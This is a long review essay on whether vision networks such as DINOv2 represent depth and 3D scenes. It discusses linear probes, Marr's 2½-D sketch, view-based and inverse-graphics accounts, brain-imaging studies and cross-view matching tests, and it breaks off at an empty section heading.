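The paper attributes the differences to the training tasks, but the amount of data may matter too, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images and the standard version of MAE from about 1.3 million. The comparison of edge targets in LingBot-Vision avoids this problem, but its effects are much smaller. Zhou and colleagues also give no results for an untrained network or raw pixels in their main comparisons. MAE is a partial substitute for these baselines because it has the same size and general design as DINOv2, and the probe had the same number of weights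 for both models.

### Editing the tokens in front of the probe

The probe in this study has a table of weights, W, with one row for each of the 256 distances. Singular value decomposition breaks W into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the probe's output responds to each. Zhou and colleagues kept only the part of each activation that lay along the top k directions and passed the result through the unchanged probe.

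The probes needed only a few directions in the 4,096-dimensional space formed by joining activations from four layers. With k = 32 directions, MAE kept more than 98 per cent of its linear score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64 to reach its full score. MAE seems to need fewer only because its full score is much lower; its 32 directions yield a δ₁ of about 0.59. In the published images, the layout of a room is visible with just eight DINOv2 directions, whereas basic outlines appear only with 64 or more MAE directions.

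The small number of directions is not very surprising, because depth is a single quantity. Sanghavi's probe reads it from one direction by design, and even in a probe with 256 outputs, the outputs for neighbouring distances need similar weights. The top directions were also similar when the researchers retrained the probe from three random starting points. For DINOv2, the similarity was above 0.93 (with 1 as the maximum) for up to 16 directions, but it was low from 64 onwards. The main directions therefore don't depend on the starting point of one training run, although they may have no special role in the network.

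The researchers also tried random directions, as well as what remained of the activations after they removed the top ones. In both cases δ₁ fell below 0.18, which they take as evidence that the depth information the probe can read is concentrated in the top directions. They call the method a subspace intervention. But nothing in the vision network runs after the edit. Let h be the activation at one position, and let Q be the operation that keeps only the chosen directions. Then

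W(Qh) = (WQ)h.

Editing the activation is the same calculation as trimming the probe, so the experiment can show which parts of the activation the probe uses but not which parts the network uses.

For the same reason, the low scores are partly a product of the method, which ranks directions by how strongly the probe responds to them. Removing the top directions leaves the probe with little to respond to, and random directions mostly miss the ones it uses. In both cases, depth information may still be present in a form this probe does not detect. Testing this would require training a new probe on the remaining activations. If the new probe also failed, that would be much better evidence that the top directions contain all the linearly available depth information.

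### Which layers make depth available

A probe given layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of DINOv2-L put more than 72 per cent of its weight, measured by squared size, on layers 12 and 18, and only about 10 per cent on the last layer. The probes for iBOT and MAE spread their weight more evenly. These percentages can misstate how much a probe relies on each layer unless the researchers first bring all layers to the same scale, because a layer with larger activations needs smaller weights to have the same effect.

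Training a separate probe on each layer avoids this. In DINOv2-L, surface normals were easiest to read at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24, the last. The depth peak is therefore close to the end of the network, although Zhou and colleagues describe geometry as peaking in the middle layers. *DINOv3* likewise reports that depth peaks around layer 32 of 40, where results are only slightly better than at the last layer. In MAE and iBOT, normals also peak early, but the peaks for depth and object categories are not clearly separated.

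Later layers can't gain information about the scene, so the rise towards layer 21 must come from a change in format. The fall afterwards could come from lost information or another change in format. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more abstract information about objects replaces geometry. The timing is consistent with this, but doesn't show that the network uses depth to recognise objects, since depth and object information could develop from the same earlier features without depending on each other.

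### How the picture gets onto the screen

Published depth pictures look far more detailed than the grids of tokens they come from. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives a recipe similar to the one for DINOv2. The researchers pad a photograph of 480 by 640 pixels until both sides are multiples of 14, which gives 35 rows of 46 patches, or 1,610 tokens. They enlarge the grid of tokens by a factor of four, convert the readout into depths, and stretch the result to 480 by 640. The finished picture has 307,200 pixels, about 190 for every token, and interpolation makes it smooth. Zhou and colleagues left their pictures unsmoothed to show what the tokens provide, and those pictures look patchy.

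The layout comes from the grid in which the researcher arranges the probe's estimates, and the scores don't measure this arrangement. RMSE and δ₁ only compare each estimate with the measurement for the same place. If a researcher shuffled the estimates and the measurements in the same way, the picture would turn into noise but both scores would stay the same. Even a perfect score would not be evidence that anything in the network is laid out like the scene.

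The labels used to train a probe determine what its picture shows. A probe trained on depth in metres outputs depth in metres, and one trained on inverse depth (1/Z) gives near objects larger values. Zhou and colleagues produced pictures of depth, surface normals and object categories from the same frozen DINOv2. The three sets of labels selected different information from one set of activations, so it would be odd to conclude that the network contains three pictures.

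The remaining finding about the network is still substantial. A patch of white wall looks much the same at two metres as at six, so its pixels alone give little indication of its distance. By the later layers of DINOv2, the token for that patch contains a good estimate, which must draw on the rest of the photograph. A simple readout can recover the estimate using the same weights at every position and in new photographs. The network could in principle have encoded depth differently in different parts of the image. Transformers make a common code likely because each layer applies the same weights to all tokens, but MAE's low score shows that this design doesn't guarantee a good one. Probes have therefore found depth values that are local and linearly available, much more so in some trained networks than in others.

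### Whether a field of depth values is a picture

Someone might reply that this is all "picture" should mean, since each token belongs to a place in the image and holds a depth for that place. A computer file can store a depth map as just a sequence of numbers plus a convention about where each row ends, and nobody denies that the file contains a depth map. Requiring more of a network would hold it to a stricter standard than ordinary digital images.

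The comparison is partly fair, because each token carries its position code, so the link between estimates and places doesn't exist only in the researcher's mind. But a list of sentences such as "patch 17 is 2.3 metres away" would also meet this standard. The debate about mental imagery was about how pictures differ from descriptions, and this definition doesn't distinguish between them.

An image file also has a functional space in Kosslyn's sense, because software that blurs the image or finds its edges combines each value with those beside it. A linear probe never does this. The network's later layers might combine neighboring depth values, but a depth score doesn't show whether they do.

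If any spatially aligned set of depth values counts as a picture, then DINOv2 contains one. Using the word this way adds nothing to the probe results. It does not imply that the network can scan across the scene, measure the gap between a chair and the wall behind it, or work out how the room would look from the other side.

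## Marr's account of depth and whether networks follow it

In his posthumous book *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr proposed that the visual system, partway through its work, computes something close to a field of distances, one for each direction of view. He thought such a field was useful because it puts facts about surfaces, which an image only implies, into a form that later processes can use directly, and not because it is a picture. Whether a vision network does the same depends on what Marr meant by a representation.

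### Making information explicit

Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit, together with the rules by which it does so. He used numerals as an example. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic numeral breaks the number into powers of ten (3 × 10 + 7), and the binary one breaks it into powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). Each system makes some facts easier to see than others. For example, 1000 is obviously a power of ten when written in Arabic numerals, but this is hard to tell from its binary form, 1111101000. Multiplication is also much easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

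Explicitness in this sense is different from resemblance. The numeral 37 makes the digits 3 and 7 explicit without resembling the number. A bar 37 millimetres long resembles the number in the way a thermometer column resembles a temperature, but someone would have to measure the bar to find the digits.

Information can be decodable from a representation without being explicit in it. The numeral 8,633 determines the number's prime factors, and a patient person can work them out, but only "89 × 97" makes them explicit. The pixels of a photograph likewise contain depth without making it explicit.

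A linear probe comes closer to testing for explicitness than a powerful decoder does, because it does little processing of its own. It still falls short of Marr's definition, because he counted the rules for reading a representation as part of it, and a probe's rule comes from the researcher rather than the network.

### From edges to surfaces to objects

Marr proposed three main stages. Suppose someone looks at a mug on a desk, with a wall behind it.

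The primal sketch describes the image by marking where brightness changes sharply and grouping these changes into edges, bars, blobs and line endings. The outline of the mug and the border of its shadow on the desk are both edges, and nothing at this stage distinguishes a real boundary from a shadow.

The 2½-D sketch describes the visible surfaces. It gives the surface's orientation and rough distance in each direction from the viewer, and marks where either changes abruptly. Distance now jumps at the mug's outline, from the mug to the wall, but not at the border of the shadow, because the desk continues flat beneath it. Marr thought stereo vision, motion, shading and texture could all contribute to this one description. It is viewer-centred, so it changes when the mug turns, and it leaves out the back of the mug.

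The 3-D model describes an object relative to axes fixed in the object. A mug, for instance, is an upright cylinder with a handle on one side. This description stays the same when the mug turns. Marr and his colleague Keith Nishihara wanted it for recognition, because a single stored model could then match the mug from any side.

The 2½-D sketch is a depiction in its two dimensions of direction, because neighbouring entries stand for neighbouring directions. It represents distance and orientation only as values attached to those entries. Marr drew the orientations as small needles standing out from the surface, which helps readers, but the theory would work just as well if two numbers gave the surface's orientation in each direction.

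The distances and orientations in Marr's sketch also constrain each other, because the distances at two neighbouring points largely fix the orientation of the surface between them. For example, a surface that recedes by one centimetre for every centimetre across has a slope of 45 degrees. Depth scores alone can't show whether a network's information is consistent in this way. To test this, a researcher could train one probe on distance and another on surface normals, then check whether the slopes implied by the first probe's output agree with the orientations predicted by the second, especially where both are wrong. Matching errors would suggest that both probes draw on a common description of the surface. If the outputs contradicted each other, the network would hold useful information about distance and orientation, but little resembling Marr's sketch.

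Glennerster and Stazicker point out in *Perception and action without 3D coordinate frames* that Marr and Nishihara wanted the sketch to stay the same across certain eye movements. This rules out a plain retinal layout, but Marr and Nishihara never clearly specified another coordinate system.

### Recognition from stored views

The oldest rival to Marr's final stage holds that the brain stores many views of an object, rather than an object-centred model, and compares the current view with all of them. If the brain has stored views of a face at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, the same face turned by 20 degrees matches the frontal view best. Recognition should therefore get worse as a face turns away from the nearest stored view, whereas a complete 3-D model would work equally well at all angles.

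A system that stores separate views of a face can still give the same answer for every view. A later unit only has to respond whenever any of the stored views of one person matches. Because this works without any description of the face's shape, view-tolerant recognition is weak evidence that a network has a 3-D model.

Glennerster and Stazicker note that comparisons between deep networks and the part of the monkey brain that processes objects have strengthened the view-based account. They also acknowledge its limits. A store of flat views may be enough to recognise a mug from many sides, but not to perceive how far its handle sticks out.

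### Inverse graphics in the macaque brain

A computer graphics program computes an image from an object's shape and posture, the camera's position and the lighting. According to the inverse-graphics account, vision runs this process backwards. The account keeps Marr's idea that vision proceeds from image to surfaces to solid objects, and adds that the intermediate steps should correspond to those of a graphics program in reverse order.

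Yilmaz, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on macaques in *Multiarea processing in body patches of the primate inferotemporal cortex*. They trained the Body Inference Network to produce 3D human and monkey bodies from images with 3D labels. They compared its layers with recordings from two body-responsive regions of the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area on the lower side of the brain that is important for recognising objects. After training, the network's layers matched the steps of a graphics program in reverse, and the two brain regions matched those steps in the same order. Neuroscience News' *Inverse Graphics* describes a progression from the flat image, through a "2.5D" stage that depends less on the view, to a representation of a 3D body that stays stable across large changes of view. The usual account, as Yale Scientific summarises it, is that inferotemporal cortex works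 like a convolutional network trained to tell categories and individuals apart.

Ilker Yildirim, the senior author, takes the match as evidence that the goal of vision is a three-dimensional understanding of objects. That is a broad conclusion to draw from bodies alone, but human data offer some support. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* reports that two body-responsive areas of the human brain encode three-dimensional body pose independently of viewpoint, and that the area closer to the front of the brain is more tolerant to changes of view.

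Yilmaz and colleagues trained their network with 3D bodies as targets, so its final output was bound to be three-dimensional, and only the intermediate steps could emerge by themselves. Their tests of the currently dominant vision models are more informative about ordinary networks. None of these models, whether trained with or without labels, matched graphics in reverse.

### Seeing as a set of responses

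Andrew Glennerster, who studies 3D vision at the University of Reading, rejects the assumption that Marr and inverse graphics share, which is that the brain reconstructs the scene. Glennerster (2022), in *Understanding 3D vision as a policy network*, borrows a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy specifies which action to take in which situation:

π(a | s, g).

Here a is an action, s is the current sensory state and g is the current goal. A baby who can look at five objects has 5 × 4 = 20 possible eye movements from one object to another. If the baby stores the right movement for each pair of current object and desired object, the stored movements amount to knowledge of where the objects lie relative to one another, without any axes or origin.

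Rotating the eyes provides no information about distance, but moving the head does. If the head moves 10 centimetres sideways, an object one metre away shifts by almost 6 degrees, while a tree 100 metres away shifts by less than a tenth of a degree. Points whose directions hardly change relative to one another must be far away, and anything that shifts against them must be near. Similarly, Glennerster would measure the slant of a surface relative to one that faces the viewer squarely, and the height of a bump relative to the surface it sits on. Marr's 2½-D sketch then becomes a network of views connected by movements. On this account, someone perceives a cube when each head movement brings the view that a cube would give, and would not perceive one if the same views came in random order.

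The basic operation is simple. The brain compares a long list of current firing rates, r, with many stored lists of the same length, wᵢ, and picks the best match:

k = argmaxᵢ (wᵢ · r).

Each stored list has an output attached, often a movement. The comparison wᵢ · r is the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes.

Using a distinction like Marr's between content and format, Glennerster and Stazicker accept that people perceive individual objects as having height, width and depth, but deny that perception generally represents every location in the visible scene relative to one origin and three axes. They give three main arguments for this denial.

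One problem is that nobody has explained how neurons could do the conversion. The early visual cortex has something like a small 3D frame, with two dimensions for direction and one for binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images), but it covers only part of the scene and moves with the eye. To turn it into a frame fixed in the room, the brain would have to reroute the signals every time the head turned. A detailed model by Byrne and colleagues needs 20 copies of the map just for different head directions. If the observer also walks, the rerouting depends on each object's distance and the direction of each step, and Glennerster knows of no worked-out neural proposal for that.

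The second argument concerns behaviour. In an experiment in Glennerster's laboratory, people in an expanding virtual scene compared the distances of two objects at a time. Their judgements were highly repeatable, but no placement of four objects in space could make them all true. They judged A to be farther than B, B farther than D, D farther than C, and C farther than A.

Finally, Glennerster and Stazicker argue that neurons are known to compare one list of numbers with stored ones. Marr himself proposed a model of this kind for the cerebellum in 1969.

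The behavioural evidence is striking, but it comes from an expanding room, which is a very unusual place. People may rely on different cues for different pairs when the cues conflict, and still have a consistent map of a room that keeps its size. The theory's positive claim also excludes very little. Glennerster and Stazicker admit that matching against stored states is extremely general, and that the stored states could themselves be 3D maps. The theory's empirical content must therefore come from its denial of such maps, which they propose ways to test. For example, someone could stare at a fixed point while a pattern moves in the corner of their eye, then turn their head without moving their gaze. If the after-effect of the motion depended on the pattern's position relative to the head, even though head position was irrelevant to the task, the brain would be keeping a head-centred map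 that, according to the theory, it doesn't need.

### What a probe should find on each account

| Account | What a probe should find | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Marr's stages | Edges first, then viewer-centred distance and orientation, then a shape that stays the same when the object turns | Object-centred shape without an earlier description of surfaces, or no object-centred shape at all |
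| Stored views | Viewpoint and identity, but no object-centred shape | Accurate object-centred shape for views unlike any in training |
| Inverse graphics | Shape, posture and viewpoint as separate quantities, appearing in the reverse of a graphics program's order | The same quantities in a different order |
| Policy | Whatever the network's task requires, without one set of coordinates that fits every task | One consistent set of coordinates behind unrelated tasks |

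An ordinary depth probe on single photographs hardly distinguishes between these accounts. Marr's account and inverse graphics require the distances of visible surfaces to be available at some stage, and the other two allow it, since a view-based network could have depth as a by-product and a network that steers a robot may well need information about what is near.

Zhan and colleagues compared pairs of regions, but they could not have found the inconsistency that Glennerster's laboratory found, because a classifier that gives each region a single number can never put A in front of D and also D in front of A. A suitable test would train a readout on pairs without forcing its answers to be consistent, then look for contradictions. Finding a consistent order in a network's activations would still not show that the network uses that order for every judgement.

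An artificial agent provides some evidence for the policy account. Glennerster writes that Muryy and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to move from the place shown in one image to the place shown in another, and found that its internal states contained very little information about the agent's location.

Glennerster also cites networks that, given one or two images of a room, generate the view from a new position. *Neural scene representation and rendering* describes one, the Generative Query Network, which builds an internal representation from several views and uses it to predict others. Glennerster concludes that tasks that seem to require a 3D representation can be done without any 3D geometry. This conclusion is too strong, because the network might have learned something that works like a 3D model even though its designers did not build one in. Its success at predicting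 views can't rule this out.

### Surfaces in the scene regions of the brain

Brain research on rooms shows how hard it is to tell a description of surfaces from a description of the image. Three regions of the human brain respond more to scenes than to single objects: the occipital place area, the parahippocampal place area and the retrosplenial complex. Many researchers think these regions encode the layout of walls and floors. In 2019 Lescroart and Gallant showed people computer-generated films and found that a model of 3D surfaces predicted activity in these regions better than a model of simple image features.

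Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, obtained the opposite result with photographs. They scanned eight people who looked at 300 photographs, mostly of indoor scenes, and tried to predict the activity of each small volume of brain tissue from three descriptions of the images:

- a global surface model with 27 numbers, giving the share of the image taken up by each combination of three distances and nine surface directions;
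- a surface model with 108 numbers, giving the same shares separately for each quarter of the image;
- a baseline of 300 Gabor wavelets, small striped patterns that measure how strongly the image contains stripes of a given width and direction at a given place.

The Gabor model predicted activity better than both surface models in all three regions. The researchers then asked what each model added to the other. The unique contribution of the surface model is

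unique 3D = R²(both models) − R²(Gabor alone),

where R² is the share of the variation in activity that a model predicts. If both models together explained 10 per cent, Gabor wavelets alone 9 and surfaces alone 4, the surfaces would contribute 1 per cent of their own, the wavelets 6, and the remaining 3 would be shared. In the actual data, the surface models made no significant unique contribution in the main analysis. Even if one credited them with everything the two models shared, the Gabor model would still have explained more. One surface model made a small unique contribution in one region after the researchers corrected for how reliable the measurements were.

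Motion in the films may explain the earlier result. When a camera moves through a room, near surfaces sweep across the image faster than distant ones. Lescroart and Gallant computed their baseline from still frames, so it contained no motion, and the surface model's success may reflect responses to movement.

Shafer-Skelton and colleagues leave open the possibility that these regions represent 3D layout. The regions might encode surfaces through combinations of stripes at different places, which are themselves cues to depth, as when the lines of a floor converge. A complete enough set of wavelets would reproduce the whole photograph. The surface models were also coarse. Marr's sketch has an entry for every direction of view, while the finer of the two models only recorded what was in each quarter of the image and sorted all distances into three groups. The researchers acknowledge that this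 gave the wavelets an advantage in spatial detail. The results therefore rule out two particular surface models and remove one of the better reasons for thinking that scene regions contain explicit surfaces.

Research on networks has the same problem, which suggests another control for depth probes. Besides raw pixels and an untrained network's activations, researchers could fit the probe to Gabor features of the image. Only a score above that baseline would be evidence that the network computes anything about surfaces beyond the edges and textures that usually accompany them.

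### Flat, shallow and solid faces

The most direct test of Marr's stages in artificial networks appears at first to support him almost perfectly. In *Revisiting Marr in Face*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024) attached what they call graphics probes to layers 3, 5 and 11 of a 12-layer transformer that processed photographs of faces. A graphics probe uses information from a layer to produce a depth map, a map of the surface's own colours (its albedo), a camera position and the lighting. A renderer combines these into an image, and training makes that image as similar as possible to the original photograph. The training doesn't compare the depth map with measured depth, so the map is whatever helps reproduce the photograph.

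The images included about 200,000 pictures of celebrities and about 19,000 renderings from laser scans of 41 heads, each seen from 13 angles. The depth maps were flat at layer 3. At layer 5 they looked like a low-relief sculpture, with visible facial features but hardly any depth, and at layer 11 they showed solid faces. The camera always pointed straight at the surface at layers 3 and 5, but at layer 11 it turned by up to about 50 degrees either way around a face that itself faced forwards. Zhu and colleagues interpret these changes as Marr's progression from a 2D image through a 2½-D sketch to an object-centred 3-D model.

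They found the same order in four other networks. The table shows their measure, in thousandths, of how much depth and one component of the surface normal vary within a depth map.

| Network | Depth: low, middle, high | Normal: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Window transformer (main network) | 0.21, 1.99, 16.3 | 1.2, 52.4, 41.8 |
| Swin transformer | 0.19, 1.93, 18.1 | 1.9, 31.0, 64.4 |
| Standard vision transformer | 0.18, 0.76, 18.7 | 1.7, 35.3, 43.3 |
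| ResNet18 | 0.26, 1.12, 18.4 | 2.9, 26.4, 63.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.21, 2.59, 15.4 | 2.7, 29.8, 59.6 |

The jump from the middle to the high level is large in every network, although VGG16 only just passes 15, the threshold Zhu and colleagues set for true 3D shape.

An ordinary probe leaves the network's weights fixed, but Zhu and colleagues used the error between the redrawn face and the photograph to train the network itself, and they describe no other training task. Their experiment is therefore about networks that learned to redraw faces through a 3D renderer. It doesn't show how a network trained to recognise people, or one like DINOv2, represents a face. The renderer also took depth, albedo, viewpoint and lighting as its inputs, so every level's activations had to be translated into those quantities, whether or not they were organised that way.

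Rendering explains much of the rest. When the camera looks straight at a surface, as it did at the lower levels, depth barely shows in the image, because shading depends on the surface's slope and not on how far it extends towards the viewer. A probe can therefore produce a convincing image of a face from an almost flat sheet with small, steep wrinkles. This seems to have happened in the main network, since the normals vary more at the middle level than at the top. Flattening a solid face would have made all its slopes gentler, so the normals would have varied less.

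Depth starts to matter when the camera turns, because a turn by an angle θ moves a point at a distance z in front of the centre of the head sideways by z sin θ. With a turn of 30 degrees, the tip of a nose 10 centimetres in front of the centre moves 5 centimetres. A flat face can't produce this effect, so a probe that describes turned faces by turning the camera has to learn a solid shape. The shallow depth and the fixed camera at the lower levels are therefore part of the same result, not independent confirmations of Marr.

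Part of the training also pushed the network towards an object-centred description. Alongside the normal comparison, Zhu and colleagues redrew each face with its shape and colours mirrored, and compared that version with the same photograph. If the photograph shows a face turned to the left and the depth map describes it as seen, the mirrored version is turned to the right and doesn't match. If the depth map instead describes a face looking straight ahead, with the turn treated as part of the camera angle, mirroring changes little and both versions match. The training could reduce this pressure by giving less weight to asymmetrical parts of a face, but it still rewarded the same arrangement that appeared at the top.

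The lower layers couldn't easily use this, because in the main network they received too little of the face. A probe token at layer 3 had access to a window a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the image, and one at layer 5 to a window half as wide and half as high. Tokens didn't receive information from the entire image until layer 11. It is hard to tell how far a head has turned when only a quarter of it is visible. The move from flat to solid faces could therefore reflect the growing window rather than a sequence of stages.

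The standard vision transformer is the best evidence against this objection. Its tokens can draw on the whole image from the first layer, and it still produced flat, then shallow, then solid faces, so window size can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps working out the turn of a head takes several layers of computation. That would fit Marr's account, but also almost any other account in which harder inferences come later.

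Other findings from the experiment also have alternative explanations. At the middle level, two of the four probes responded mostly to faces turned left and the other two to faces turned right. This could reflect stored views, as in the view-based account, but it could also arise because each probe saw a different quarter of the image and the visible features of a turned face lie mostly on one side. The depth of the top level rose suddenly around the fifteenth round of training, shortly after the variation in the middle level's normals had neared its peak. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the top level could not develop until the middle one had. The timing is compatible with that, but to show it they would have to disrupt the middle level and find that the rise at the top was delayed.

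A further experiment is more informative about causes. When the researchers trained the network only on frontal faces, or only on profiles at a single angle, no level developed a solid shape. The network evidently recovers depth when depth helps to account for differences between views, not just because faces have it. This fits the rendering argument, and it suggests that training data without varied views may not teach a network depth.

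The labels "2½-D" and "3-D" are also looser than Marr's. His 2½-D sketch includes rough distances, so a nose should stick out by about the right amount, which it doesn't in a low-relief sculpture. The solid face at the top level is still a depth map of the front of the head, whereas Marr's 3-D model is made of volumes arranged around axes. Zhu and colleagues report how much the shapes vary but not how well they match the laser scans, so it is unclear whether the wrinkles at the middle level follow the real orientation of the skin. Faces are also a very favourable case because, unlike living rooms, they all have similar shapes, are nearly symmetrical and have an obvious front.

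A stricter version of the experiment would freeze networks trained for other purposes, fit graphics probes to them without the mirror comparison, give every layer the same view of the image, and run the same probes on a network with random weights. If low relief still appeared before solid shape, and only in the trained networks, Marr's stages would have much better support.

### Sketches that engineers build in

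Engineers have found Marr's middle stage useful. Zhu and colleagues review several systems that first estimate a depth map or a map of surface normals from a photograph and then construct the full 3D shape. Jiajun Wu and colleagues named theirs MarrNet in 2017. Later systems added a check that penalises unrealistic shapes, or a further step that maps the visible surface onto a sphere and fills in the hidden parts. The intermediate step helps because visible surfaces are easier to estimate than complete objects. A system that learns the second step from computer-generated shapes also transfers better to real photographs when it starts from surfaces rather than pixels.

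These systems don't show that networks develop such a sketch without help, because their designers decide that one part of the network must output depth or normals and usually train it with the correct answers. The later part then works better, which shows that surface descriptions are good inputs for reconstructing shapes. A network trained only on the final task is never rewarded for having a sketch, and it may find another method that works well enough. Zhu and colleagues call it an open question whether networks form the sequence naturally when nobody supplies 2.5D or 3D targets.

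DINOv2 is a better test, because its training involved neither depth nor a renderer. Linear probes recover surface normals and depth most accurately somewhat before the last layer, and object categories most accurately at the last layer. This order loosely resembles Marr's, in which surfaces come before objects. But the same tokens hold all three kinds of information over many layers, and none of these probes tested for an object-centred shape. A network that went directly from surface cues to categories, as the view-based account proposes, could produce the same three peaks in probe accuracy.

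## Whether networks keep track of a scene across viewpoints

Suppose a cup and a lamp stand on a table between two cameras that face each other four metres apart. The cup is 1.5 metres from the first camera and the lamp is 2.5 metres from it. From the second camera, these distances are swapped. Both depth maps are correct, but someone with only one of them could read it as a description of the table or as just a description of the photograph, with a number for each place in the picture. The two readings differ only once the camera moves.

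In a description of the scene, the cup and the lamp stay in the same places after the move, and only the camera's position changes. A point at depth d metres from the second camera is at depth 4 − d metres from the first, so a cup at 2.5 metres in one photograph is at 1.5 metres in the other. A network can use this rule to connect the depths in the two photographs only if it has information about where the second camera stands.

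To describe a scene across viewpoints, a network needs internal states that either change systematically with the viewpoint (equivariance) or place everything in one set of coordinates. Features that stay the same across views would not be enough, since a network that only recognises cups could have them too.

### Good surfaces, poor matches

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) proposed that a network is aware of three dimensions if it encodes the visible surfaces and represents the same surface consistently in different views.

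To test the part about surfaces, they trained decoders similar to DPT on several layers of each frozen network. They chose nonlinear decoders because they saw no reason to expect networks to encode 3D properties linearly, so their scores show what a fairly capable decoder can extract. On the rooms of NYU Depth V2, the estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth for 93 per cent of pixels with DINOv2, 83 per cent with Stable Diffusion and 68 per cent with MAE. It was 52 per cent with CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

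They also used NAVI, which has photographs of 36 objects in many poses and places. Decoders trained to give an object's depth in metres mostly learned its average distance, so the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 to 1. The scores fell to 69, 52, 36 and 25 per cent, though the rescaling changes what the score measures. Objects are a better test than rooms in one respect, because they appear in so many poses that rules such as "the floor points up" don't help. CLIP's surface normals look blurry but roughly right for rooms and are clearly wrong for objects.

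If a network's estimates of depth and surface orientation come from one description of the surface, as in Marr's sketch, their errors should tend to coincide. In these experiments, the correlation between DINOv2's depth and orientation errors was 0.37 across images and only 0.13 across pixels. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the two estimates rely on different visual cues. These low correlations are only weak evidence against a common description, because some mistakes, such as a wrong scale for the whole room, cause errors in depth but not in orientation.

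For consistency across views, they trained nothing. They took a point p in one photograph and looked for the point in another photograph whose features were most similar. To discard doubtful matches, they compared the distance D to the best match, q₀, with the distance to the runner-up, q₁:

r = 1 − D(p, q₀) / D(p, q₁).

If the distances are 0.1 and 0.4, r is 0.75, and if they are 0.1 and 0.11, r is about 0.09. The researchers kept the 1,000 matches with the highest r and calculated the percentage that landed close enough to the true point. The table gives these percentages for NAVI objects, grouped by the angle between the two views. Each row uses whichever of four tested layers had the best average.

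| Network | Learned to | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match views and infer hidden patches | 91 | 69 | 46 | 32 |
| DeiT III | classify images | 92 | 63 | 34 | 22 |
| Stable Diffusion | generate images from text | 91 | 59 | 26 | 11 |
| SAM | outline objects | 89 | 56 | 25 | 13 |
| MAE | fill in missing pixels | 77 | 43 | 20 | 11 |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 42 | 26 | 16 | 11 |

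Stable Diffusion does as well as DINOv2 at matching when the views are similar, but only a third as well as DINOv2 when they are far apart. In rooms, the score of its best layer falls from 66 per cent for angles below 15 degrees to 8 per cent for angles above 60. Two photographs from opposite corners of a room can still show many of the same surfaces, so a lack of overlap doesn't fully explain the drop. In one example, matching failed even though the object had only turned within the plane of the picture, which leaves the same surfaces visible.

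When Stable Diffusion had to match the parts of different chairs seen from very different angles, it confused one leg with another and one seat corner with another, but seldom a leg with a corner. Its features seem to combine the kind of part with its place in the image, as in "the chair leg on the right", rather than its place in the room. When the camera moves around the chair, that leg shifts to the left and another leg fits the description. Systems that build 3D models from image generators sometimes produce animals with several faces, and El Banani and colleagues suspect that the two problems are connected.

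They conclude that the networks are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions. Across networks, correlations among scores for depth and surface normals were above 0.82, but those scores correlated much more weakly with scores for matching across large changes of view. They offer two possible explanations. The networks may hold separate descriptions of different views, with links between them, much like the account of stored views. Or good image features may be enough to do well on visible surfaces.

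### Why matching is a doubtful test

Searching for the most similar features across two photographs favours networks whose features don't change with the viewpoint. A network can fail this test because it encodes depth, which does change, and it can pass without encoding any geometry. Suppose a token has three entries, for "cup", "lamp" and depth in metres minus 2. The cup's token is (0.3, 0, −0.5) in the first photograph and (0.3, 0, 0.5) in the second, where the lamp's token is (0, 0.3, −0.5). The distance from the first cup token to the second is 1, but to the lamp token it is only about 0.42, so the search matches the cup to the lamp. Without the depth entry, the two cup tokens would be identical and the search would match them.

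Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, found that the two kinds of test give different results. They fed video clips to frozen networks and trained a probe on the features of four frames. The probe estimated each frame's depth map, the camera's movement, and a point map, which gives the 3D position of every visible point in the first camera's coordinates. In the cup example, a correct point map puts the cup at 1.5 metres in both photographs.

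The table shows results for DL3DV, a collection of large, cluttered scenes. The researchers rescaled all scenes to a common size, so the errors have no unit, and they multiplied the point errors by ten. The camera score, from 0 to 1, measures how often and how closely the probe gets both the camera's rotation and direction of movement right to within 30 degrees.

| Network | Learned from | Point error | Depth error | Camera score |
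|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAN2.1-14B | generating video | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | generating video | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstructions | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |
| V-JEPA | video without labels | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| DINOv2 | single images | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |

DINOv2 is better than V-JEPA at estimating depth within each frame but far worse at placing the frames in a common space. A network can therefore produce a good depth map for every view and still represent the scene as a whole poorly.

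Huang and colleagues also measured how well features match across views in a second dataset, which consists of single objects filmed from all sides. Features from DINOv2 and V-JEPA matched very well, but the 3D probe did much worse on them than on features from the best video generator. Among the video generators, those with better matching also gave better 3D estimates, so matching may be a fair way to compare similar networks but not networks from different families. The researchers suggest that matching suffers because video networks encode local motion, which can differ between frames for the same point, and because the noise they have to add to a generator's input makes its features less alike. They didn't test either explanation.

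The comparison puts DINOv2 at a disadvantage because it processed each frame separately. None of its tokens could contain anything about where the other cameras stood, so the probe had to work that out alone, and DINOv2's score mainly shows how much the probe can contribute. The probe is a four-layer transformer that combines information within and between frames. The video generators' better scores therefore show that their features make 3D structure easier to recover, but not that the generators have already put the frames into one set of coordinates. These scores are strong evidence of a usable marker but weak evidence of a structural correspondence. Halving the width of the probe made all the errors larger but did not change the order of the networks tested. The reference values came from another network, VGGT, which reconstructs scenes from many images, and not from a laser scanner.

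### Taking another point of view

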